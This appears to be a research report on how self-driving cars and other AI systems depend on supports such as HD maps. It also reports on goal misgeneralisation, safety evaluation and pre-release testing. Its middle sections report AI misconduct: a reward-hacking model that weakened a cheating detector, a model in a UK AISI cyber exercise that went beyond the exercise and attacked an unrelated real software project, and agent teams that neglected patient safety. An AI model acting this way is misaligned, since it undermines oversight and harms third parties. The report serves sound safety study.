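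This objection mostly doesn't apply to HD maps, because the company pays for them and pedestrians can still use the street as before. Under the EU regulation, member states also don't have to set aside areas, routes or parking facilities for these vehicles. But some burdens do fall on others, including the road crew asked to report each closure and the drivers stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. Asking a crew to file a notice seems fair, but making the crew's safety depend on that notice would not be, so a car has to be able to handle a closure that nobody reported.

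### Setting limits and detecting an exit

Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to show that the car can drive safely within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for. The car must also detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing over to a driver or by stopping with as little risk as possible. If the developer can't show this, they may have to narrow the conditions. BSI adds that users also need to know the limits, and calls the result "informed safety".

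Some exits are easy to detect. A car can use its position to detect when it has reached the edge of its service area. Exits caused by weather are harder to detect because the danger increases gradually. Fraunhofer's *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* gives the example of a German rule that the gap to the car in front, in metres, should be at least half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h that is 50 metres, or 1.8 seconds. People leave a larger gap when it starts to rain, but an automated car does so only if its designers designed it to. Fraunhofer warns that adapting while driving may not always be possible or sufficient. In that case the car has to treat the rain as an exit.

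The hardest condition to check is whether a support is correct. Suppose a company defines its ODD as "mapped streets in Phoenix in dry weather". A car on a sunny Phoenix street with an outdated map would still be within its ODD and would pass a check of location and weather. If the definition were "streets where the map matches the road", the car would be outside its ODD and would have to respond. A company could abuse such a definition by calling every mistake at roadworks an exit from the ODD. EU law makes that harder because it lists roadworks and police officers among the things a car may have to detect and handle within its ODD.

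The map can also show where the car is allowed to drive. The NDS Association, an industry body for digital maps, describes a system in which a server marks roads or lanes as allowed or prohibited and the car checks these marks as it drives. An operator could use this to close a flooded road to a whole fleet at once. But a car that has lost its data connection might still have an outdated permission, so permissions need expiry dates, as maps do.

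After detecting an exit, the car needs enough room to act. The EU regulation calls the usual response a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car slows to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

- distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time it takes to react and a is its deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second, a car needs about 31 metres at 50 km/h and 110 metres at 100 km/h. If it first recognises a closed lane 60 metres ahead at 100 km/h, it would have to brake at more than 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road and beyond it on a wet one. A test that counted this as a successful detection would make the car look safer than it is.

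### What the rules require

Of the rules that applied in 2026, the EU's are the most explicit about leaving the ODD. In the 2022 text, a fully automated vehicle must recognise the limits of its ODD, detect when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate when it will leave the ODD. At the boundary it must stop safely and warn any operator. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area. Map accuracy isn't on the list, though the list isn't exhaustive.

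The EU rules require manufacturers to disclose many of the supports their cars depend on. The approval documents must describe the car's maps and positioning, and any external equipment or services the car needs. The operating manual must set out the checks and maintenance for external equipment such as localisation markers. A 2026 European Commission amendment lets automated parking systems continue to use markers and sensors installed in the car park, which is almost exactly what Floridi means by enveloping.

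The UN forum approved two sets of rules in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same requirements, but countries apply them through their own laws. Neither was automatically in force by early December. Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027.

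AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a security company, says the rules cover both systems that need a person ready to take over and systems that don't. If a person is needed but fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International proposed guidance in April that both kinds of system must aim to stop in a safe, legal place after leaving the ODD.

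Important details remain open. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises papers from an October meeting of the UN working group. In one paper, Britain asks how to define the mitigated risk condition and what should happen to a driving feature after an exit. Another paper suggests that new requirements could cover how a car performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. Japan notes that end-to-end systems depend less on HD maps but make the cause of an accident harder to find.

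The United States has relied mainly on voluntary federal guidance. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft UN rules and noted that a country that can't adopt them must explain why in writing. In July the agency began updating its own guidance, which may include chapters on roadworks, remote help and safety cases. Comments are open until July 2027. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the agency's wider effort as regulatory relief for manufacturers. States can be stricter. California's 2018 rules required companies seeking to deploy driverless cars to certify that the cars couldn't drive themselves outside the ODD.

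Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances it is meant for. If a person is ready to take over, the car must warn them, give them enough time to respond, and cope safely if they do nothing. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so much of the detail on how a car should detect that it has left those places or circumstances was still to come.

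### Hazards without a malfunction

Older safety engineering focused on component failures, such as a corrupted map file. But a car with an outdated map may drive towards a new kerb even though its cameras, computer and map file all work as designed.

ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, addresses such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who follow it look for conditions that expose a weakness in the design, such as low sun in a camera or a misleading road layout. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They then try to reduce the risk from the known hazards to an acceptable level and to find enough of the unknown ones that the remaining risk is low. An outdated map is a known hazard in general, but developers usually don't know at which junction it will matter.

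The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its regulation, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions and, separately, hazards that occur without any system fault. Its examples of the second kind include missed detections, fog and infrastructure. A manufacturer can't satisfy the regulation just by showing that every component works.

Developers bring this evidence together in a safety case, which Sidley describes as a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address without prescribing a design or a pass mark. It was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. Under the standard, a developer makes a claim and supports it with reasons and evidence, and an assessor looks for gaps.

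For example, a company might claim that its cars stay off the pavement because the map marks the kerb. The assessor should ask how the company knows the kerb is on the map, what the car does if it isn't, and how the company tested that response. Without good answers, the claim covers only streets where the map is right. The answers also have to stay true after launch, because the street, the map and the software can all change.

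An obvious weakness of a safety case is that the company seeking approval writes it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN rules still rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This makes sense for hazards that nobody can list in advance, but it puts a heavy burden on the assessors. Another of the British papers found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no instructions for assessing them. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

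Monitoring can reveal trouble before anyone is hurt if companies count more than crashes. A European Commission paper for the same October meeting recommends also tracking near misses and risky behaviour. For a car with a map, a useful measure would be how often it had to brake hard before it detected a mismatch between the map and the road.

### Four conditions for acceptable reliance

The first condition is that the operator lists what the car relies on, including people and data connections as well as maps, because engineers can't test for the loss of a support that nobody has identified.

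Each support's failure must also be detectable in time for the car to respond, which depends on speed and visibility as well as on the detector. The car then needs a safe response that works without the failed support. If it uses its map to choose a place to pull over, a wrong map can make both the driving and the stop unsafe. Someone must also be responsible for maintaining the support and have the money to do it, because detection and response can cope with occasional failures but not with a map that nobody updates.

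| Support | Sign that it has failed | Safe response | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway track circuit | The signal turns red | The train stops | The railway |
| HD map | The sensors disagree with it, if the car can detect this | Drive slowly on sensors alone, or stop | The mapping team |
| Remote helper | No answer within a set time | Stop clear of traffic | The fleet operator |
| Attentive driver | Eyes off the road for too long | Warn the driver, then slow to a stop | The driver, with monitoring by the carmaker |

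### How much the detection rate matters

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the conditions interact. If detected mismatches never lead to a crash, then

- crashes per mile = mismatches per mile × share undetected × crashes per undetected mismatch

Suppose a car meets one mismatch between map and road per 1,000 miles, detects 99 per cent of them, and crashes once for every 50 that it misses. It will crash once per 5 million miles (0.001 × 0.01 × 0.02 crashes per mile). If it detects only 90 per cent, it will crash once per 500,000 miles. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would then have four crashes a week instead of one every two and a half weeks. The crash rate rises tenfold because the car misses 10 per cent of mismatches instead of 1 per cent.

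The map is worth having if it prevents more crashes than it causes. Suppose also that it prevents one crash per million miles by helping the car in fog and at hidden bends. The map then makes the car safer only if the car detects more than 95 per cent of mismatches. Lambert and Hays's best model caught 72 per cent of real map changes, which on these figures would mean a crash about every 180,000 miles. A robotaxi with more sensors and better software should do better, but no company has published its detection rate.

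The calculation makes several assumptions, and changing any of them can matter as much as the detection rate.

| Change to the 99 per cent example | Miles per crash |
|---|---|
| None | 5 million |
| One missed mismatch in 10 leads to a crash, instead of one in 50 | 1 million |
| One in 1,000 detected mismatches also leads to a crash | about 840,000 |

The figure of one crash per 50 has to be estimated from the mismatches that the car misses. Estimating it from all mismatches would assume that missed mismatches are as dangerous as detected ones. They may be more dangerous, because a low kerb on a dark, wet street is both hard to detect and easy to hit. The last row shows that the car's response matters too. If stopping suddenly in traffic causes even an occasional crash, the mismatches that the car detects can do more harm than those it misses, because there are so many more of them. False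 alarms, which the formula leaves out, would add more stops.

Mismatches between the map and the road aren't independent of each other. One moved kerb can mislead every car that passes until the company updates the map, so crashes may come in clusters even if the long-run average is right.

Independence matters most when a company adds another safety check. An independent check that caught 90 per cent of the mismatches the first one missed would cut the rate from one crash per 5 million miles to one per 50 million. If both checks relied on the same map, the rate might not fall.

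## Which other AI systems behave safely only in the settings they were prepared for?

Researchers have found this pattern in game-playing agents and in language models, the systems behind chatbots. They can usually identify what a game-playing agent came to rely on, because they designed its training levels. Some language models behave well in conversation but worse during long tasks, and some behave well alone but worse in a team. The cause is harder to establish in these cases.

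### A coin that was always in the same place

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on varied, computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes. But the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

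Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the goal its designers rewarded. The designers correctly rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so training could not distinguish an agent that pursued the coin from one that pursued the end of the level. The agent learned to pursue the end, as a car might learn to follow the edge on its map instead of the kerb.

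A success rate can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent with the same kind of training still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the changed levels. But a simple baseline agent, which the researchers used to judge how often an agent gets the coin just by passing it, got it in 55.50 per cent.

A little variety in training fixed most of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. An agent in a maze game, which had learned to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, needed more variety. The researchers placed the cheese within a larger and larger region around that corner during training. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, probably because the corner remains a good guess while the cheese is always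 near it.

The follow-up study tested a different remedy, an algorithm that kept learning on the changed levels without any information about rewards there. Its agent learned to seek the coin. This is useful because correct answers are rarely available in new conditions, but the system still needs a chance to learn from those conditions before its mistakes do damage.

### An agent that followed a misleading partner

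*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from game to game. During training, a partner sometimes showed it the way. The agent learned to follow the partner, and to remember the order if the partner disappeared partway through. The researchers then introduced a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

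The training had included games in which the partner disappeared, but none in which the partner was wrong. A test that only removed the partner would therefore have missed the problem, much as testing a car without its map can miss the car's reliance on a wrong map.

The agent's skill at navigating made the outcome worse with the misleading partner, because it could still move around well and so kept collecting penalties. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place and incurred little penalty.

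An agent can also create new conditions by succeeding. In another of the team's games, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. One version trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. A version trained on 100-step games had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games. Similarly, a system tested only on short tasks may never reach situations that arise in long ones.

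Shah and colleagues found a harmless version in Gopher, a large language model. They gave it ten worked examples of sums with two unknown values, in which it had to ask the user for each value before answering. It also did well on sums with one or three unknowns, which the examples didn't include. But when a sum had no unknowns, which looks easier to a person, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

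These experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not how often this happens, because the researchers designed many of the games to produce it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin case to argue that a much more capable AI could end up with a harmful goal even if its designers specified the right one. The coin case supports that possibility, but the likelihood depends on what stays constant during such a system's training, and a small game can't show that.

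### From conversation to long tasks

Companies train chat models to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. Many of the same models now work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. A bad answer in a chat does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent can do harm itself.

We often can't tell whether a language model behaves badly because its training left something out or because the training rewarded the behaviour. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest it did so because it had trained mostly on innocent questions, for which an informative answer is always good. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded answers like this one.

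An experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives more direct evidence. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had not yet had safety training and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a detector for such cheating, it tried to weaken the detector in 12 per cent of attempts.

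After the researchers gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied (which is similar to moving the coin), and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. With the third remedy, the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour.

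Training a model to use tools can also weaken its existing safety. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama chat models to use a search engine. Under one test condition, the safety of their search queries fell by up to 68.6 per cent compared with the original chat models. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that controlled how safe the queries were, and training shifted it towards the harmful end. Penalising that shift restored the original level of safety without making the models less accurate, even though the training used only harmless questions.

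Ordinary safety tests can miss such changes. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares several models after further training on examples of agents at work. All of them got worse by similar amounts on four standard benchmarks, which cover areas such as toxic language and truthfulness, but they differed clearly in how much they misbehaved in agent tasks. Their benchmark scores were therefore little help in judging which model to trust with tools.

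### The AI Security Institute's July incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

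Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work so far and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Once about four had been added, the model usually answered, when asked about the situation, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue working, it carried on the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 statements. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

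The model had the same information in both cases, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they didn't know enough about the training to check this. The question itself may also have made a difference, because it makes a model consider whether an attack would hurt someone, which models often didn't do while working. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

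Other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed the same gap, though for some it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60 per cent of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models also recognised more often that they were being tested, so the lower rate may not reflect better behaviour.

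The missing safeguards are scaffolding in this report's sense. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI runs such tests without some safeguards to find out what a model can do. The result is therefore closer to an ablation, a test with part of the system removed, than to a record of ordinary use. It shows how the model behaved without that support, which is worth knowing because any filter can fail, but it can't show how often the protected product would do the same.

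### Why safe behaviour may be harder to carry over than skill

Perhaps these failures only mean that developers need to train models on more tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that there is also a deeper difficulty. In their view, the safe way to do a task can change more abruptly from one task to the next than the quickest way does. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant:

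- Lipschitz constant = the largest value of (change in the best behaviour) / (change in the task)

Suppose a drone has to fly to a target 100 metres to the north. If the target moves a metre to the east, the best straight path moves by at most a metre, so the ratio of the path's movement to the target's is at most 1. But if a restricted area 40 metres wide lies across the middle of the route, moving the target by a metre may make it shorter to pass on the east side instead of the west. The path then jumps 40 metres, and the ratio is 40. A model that has learned from examples on both sides of the jump may blend them and fly the drone through the restricted area, just as a driving model without a route may steer between the two branches of a fork.

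Slutzky and colleagues proved their result for a simpler kind of system, in which the controller has to withstand disturbances. The safety requirement raises the constant in many cases, and under some conditions the increase can be arbitrarily large. They also trained two systems, a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handled customer-service records, to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks.

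If this holds for large models, more training on a limited set of tasks will improve safety more slowly than it improves skill. But the experiments measured how closely a model copied its teacher, which is only indirectly related to how much harm it would do. They also don't imply that safe behaviour never carries over.

There is good evidence that safe behaviour sometimes carries over to new settings. When Shah and colleagues gave the CoinRun agent more varied training, it no longer went for the wrong goal, and more varied safety training also worked in MacDiarmid's experiment. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether safe behaviour survives later training, using 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools in which even a legitimate request could lead to harm. The researchers trained models for safety and then for helpfulness, and expected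 the second round to undo much of the first, but 84 per cent of the safety gain remained. The safety training seems to have been aimed at agent tasks from the start, though, so the result is better evidence of how long such training lasts than of whether chat training carries over to agent tasks.

Developers can also train for safety directly on agent tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that teaches an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user before sensitive actions. Most of this work covers agents with a defined set of tools, where software can easily identify each action. This training is harder when the agent operates a computer by clicking on the screen.

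### Teams of agents

A model that behaves well alone may behave worse when it works with copies of itself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, all running on the same model. In the team, a manager split the job into eight parts, and each of the other eight agents programmed one part. In the basic version, the programmers could not message one another.

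In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covers at most 14 treatments, so any program within budget misses at least half the cases. Because the two goals conflicted, the researchers could see which one the agents put first.

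With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The single agent's programs must therefore have caught at least 59 per cent of cases on average, which is more than the budget allowed, so the agent working alone gave patients at least some priority over cost. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points for the two least capable models.

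In a second job, the agents had to build a news recommender that attracted many views but showed little misinformation, although most of the popular articles were misinformation. The gap was 12 to 17 points for four of the models. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the first job, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points. A good result on one job is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

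Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference on the sepsis job to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. The table shows each arrangement's advantage over the basic team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models. It also shows how much of that advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the three behaviours.

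| Arrangement | Advantage over the basic team | Advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. Most of the lead's effect disappears after the adjustment, as does most of the single agent's advantage, as we would expect if both worked by ensuring that somebody checked the finished program. The manager's document, which set out the safety requirements before the manager divided up the work, hardly changed how often agents tested or found problems. It probably made them more cautious within their own parts.

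The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. The group chat's advantage could be due to chance. It did not reliably help to have the agents review each other's work or to tell all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety.

The adjustment doesn't prove what caused the gap, because runs in which agents tested more may have differed in other ways. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, and another model graded how ethical the proposals were. The clearest gap was in Opus 4.1, an older model, and having an independent ethics lead closed it. All the models were Claude models, and the researchers chose jobs where safety conflicted with another goal, so the size of the gap in everyday work is unknown.

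Part of the problem is that developers train agents to keep to their instructions. This is usually desirable, because an agent that goes beyond its task can do damage. But when a manager divides a job into eight tasks, the safety of the finished program may not be part of any of them, as it would be if one agent had the whole job.

### What carries over from maps

Some lessons from driving apply directly to other AI systems. Developers should want separate evidence of safety before they give a model new tools, longer tasks or teammates, just as a self-driving company should before it sends its cars onto freeways. Training on varied conditions helps in both fields if it breaks the misleading link in the training data. Extra levels with the coin at the end would have taught the CoinRun agent nothing about coins, and extra frames from familiar streets did almost nothing to improve MapTRv2 on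 new ones.

But nobody can vary everything in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking tables, although she would prefer video calls. To prevent this, its designers would have needed to include a pandemic in the training data before one happened. The first car to reach a changed street has a similar problem, but its designers know that streets change and roughly how.

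The comparison is weaker for finding and repairing the dependence. An HD map is a file, so engineers can delete it, correct one kerb or give it an expiry date, and they can test the car with a correct map, a wrong map or no map. A language model's reliance on chat-like prompts or familiar tasks is spread through its weights, so there is no file to correct. Researchers also cannot test the model without a format, because every request has one. They can only compare familiar formats with unfamiliar ones. A closer parallel in driving is an end-to-end model that has stored part of its launch city in its weights.

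A tester can also measure a kerb's position to within centimetres and so establish whether the map is wrong and by how much, but whether an agent has behaved well is often a matter of judgement. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent as their standard, but a single agent can get the balance wrong too. In one of Langosco's mazes, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it usually chose the gem. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether its designers cared about colour or shape, and its training had not distinguished between the two.

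The lack of a measurable standard also makes monitoring harder. A car can check its map against lidar, which doesn't depend on the map, but an agent has no comparable instrument for measuring what its designers would want. A second copy of the same model, used as a monitor, may share the first one's blind spots, just as two safety checks that use the same map can both miss an error in it.

In other respects, software agents are easier to protect than cars. An operator can decide which files, tools and websites an agent can reach, while no robotaxi company controls the street. AISI responded to its incident partly by improving the security and monitoring of its test environments, which it says must prevent harm however the model behaves. Such controls are much more like a fence around a factory robot than a self-driving car's map. An agent can also usually pause and ask for help with little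 disruption, while a car on a freeway has to find somewhere safe to stop. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database could leave the database unusable.

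## How can hidden dependence be found before deployment?

A test team can find much of a system's hidden dependence by listing its supports and checking how the system performs when each one is removed, gradually degraded, or made to conflict with the sensors. The team should then test the system in new places that resemble the familiar ones, and release it in stages. A good benchmark score can't replace this work, because many benchmarks provide the supports in perfect condition.

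A road crew might close a freeway ramp with a sign and a row of cones while a driverless car's map still shows the ramp as open. If the car's route uses that ramp, the car should recognise the closure in time to go another way. Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs six times in Phoenix in April 2026, though the company didn't state in its recall report what the cars' maps showed.

### Benchmarks that hid what planners relied on

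*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that mostly follows lines on a map. It beat every learned planner it was compared with on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates 15-second drives from recordings of real traffic. The planner picks a lane's centre line, makes 15 candidate paths from five speeds and three sideways positions, simulates each for four seconds and drives the best one. In recorded traffic it scored 93 out of 100, while the best learned planner scored 73.

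But nuPlan gave every planner a perfect HD map and the exact position of every road user, so the score couldn't show what the planner would do if either was wrong. The planner's rule for choosing a path also closely resembled the benchmark's scoring rule, which must have raised its score.

Dauner and colleagues also ran an ablation on a small network that received only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route. Although the network had no information about other vehicles, it predicted human drivers' paths better than any rival, with a score of 86. Without the centre line, it scored 72.

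Ghosh and colleagues later tested the map-following planner in roadworks, on a different benchmark with a rougher map, and it scored only 53.0. Removing moving road users from these scenes hardly changed planners' scores, which suggests the altered layout hurt their performance more than the traffic did.

Other planners had no HD map but still relied on map data in their route instructions. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) studied models that drove in the CARLA simulator using cameras and lidar. Each model received its route as a series of target points, taken from a map and placed in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart. When the researchers forced a car out of its lane, it steered towards the next point, which brought it back. If the next point lay beyond a bend, the car could cut the corner and enter the opposing lane.

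Jaeger and colleagues then trained a version that received only commands such as "turn right". It completed 56 per cent of its route on average, compared with 84 per cent for the version with target points. The difference would have been easy to miss in the benchmark's main score, which also counts collisions and other violations. That score was 32 for one version and 39 for the other, and it varied by 8 or 9 points between training runs.

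Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found in *LEAD* that models with a better representation of the scene still had the habit of steering toward the next point they were given. If that point lay in an adjacent lane or inside an obstacle, the car steered toward it and ignored the surrounding hazards. A point beyond a closed ramp could plausibly lead such a car up the ramp. The researchers weakened the habit by supplying three points instead of one and having the model combine them with the scene earlier in its processing.

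The third case is the car's own speed, which Li and colleagues showed could matter more to a planner than its cameras. They also scored a rule that uses no cameras and continues straight ahead at the current speed. The rule's path was closer to the human driver's by the usual measure, at 0.83 metres away on average, compared with 1.25 metres for VAD when it had its cameras but no motion data. That measure does not count road-edge crossings, which were more than twice as frequent with the rule. Counting them can also mislead, because VAD got its best road-edge result when the researchers set its speed reading to zero and it planned to stay almost still.

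Newer models can still rely more on the car's recent motion than on its cameras. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. On a sample of unusual events such as roadworks, removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the model's planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras.

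Recorded drives would not have revealed the danger. In recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead, 2.5 per cent of the model's plans ran into it, compared with 58.1 per cent in simulated scenes with an obstacle placed in the car's lane. The stationary objects in the recordings were mostly cars parked at the kerb, because human drivers rarely have to brake hard for something in their lane.

### When the teacher has better information than the learner

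A dependence can also begin in a simulator, where a model often learns by copying a teacher that has information the model lacks. Suppose a car is hidden behind a blind corner in one of ten training scenes. The teacher receives the position of every car, so it brakes only in that scene. The model's camera shows the same empty corner in all ten. The model can best imitate the teacher by braking one time in ten, or a tenth as hard every time, whereas a careful driver would slow down at every blind corner.

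*RAIL* (2026) calls the result an irreducible imitation gap, because no learner limited to its own sensors can match such a teacher exactly. It proposes training the teacher to act only on information that the learner can also recover. Nguyen and colleagues made a similar change by hand, having their teacher ignore road users outside the learner's camera view and drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain. The teacher's score stayed the same, but the learner's rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about 2 km.

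On a benchmark with 150-metre routes, the same change raised the learner's score only from 83.6 to 84.9, so a team that tested only on these short routes would hardly have noticed the problem. Route length may not be the only reason for the smaller gain, because the two benchmarks also contain different scenarios.

*Pictura* (2026) tests for such a leak. The researchers hid an oncoming car behind a blind corner and recorded how fast each driving agent approached. An agent trained only on camera views learned to be cautious at the limits of its vision, while an agent with privileged data adjusted its speed to the hidden car. If a car that no sensor can detect changes how a system drives, the system is receiving information it won't have on the road. In the ramp example, the equivalent leak would be a simulator giving the car data on which ramps are closed.

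### A procedure for the closed ramp

The team should write down its limits before it starts testing, because a poor result is tempting to accept once a launch date is near. For each step, the table gives a measurement and a reason to block release. An "entry" is a run in which the car drives up the closed ramp.

| Step | What to measure | What should block release |
|---|---|---|
| List the supports | The share with a known source, owner and sign of failure | Any input to the planner that nobody can trace |
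| Remove each one | Entries without the support, compared with entries when it is present | The car carries on at normal speed after losing something it needs |
| Degrade it by steps | Entries and warnings at each level of damage | Entries begin before the car slows down or asks for help |
| Set it in conflict | Entries when the map shows the ramp as open | The upper bound on the entry rate is above the limit |
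| Move to matched places | Entries at similar ramps outside the training area | The upper bound there is above the limit, however good the result at home |
| Release in stages | Entries per closed ramp met on the road | One confirmed entry, until the team has found and fixed the cause |

The list should include everything that helps the car at the ramp and could be missing or wrong on another day. The map and the route are obvious entries. The car may also rely on notices of planned closures, the data connection that delivers them, a remote helper, and the crew's habit of setting out cones in a standard pattern. During testing, the list should also include the safety driver.

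Engineers can build the list by tracing every input to the planner back to its source and by reading past incident reports, because the fix for an incident often adds a support. Waymo's fix, for example, added one when the company began identifying planned closures in advance. For each item, the team should record its purpose and all the information it carries. A target point marks where the car should go, but if it always lies in the centre of a lane, the planner can also use it to locate the lane.

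### Removing supports and making them worse

The team runs the car at the same closed ramps, first with every support in place and then with one missing. Using the same ramps makes a small difference easier to detect. Suppose the car enters six of the ramps only when the closure notice is missing, and there are no ramps it enters only when the notice is present. If the notice made no difference, all six ramps would differ in the same direction about 3 per cent of the time.

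Removing one support at a time can miss a dependence that another support covers. For example, a closure notice and a remote helper might each stop the car when the other is missing. Ten supports make 45 pairs, so the team should start by removing pairs that could fail together. A lost data connection, for example, takes away the notice, the helper and any map update at once.

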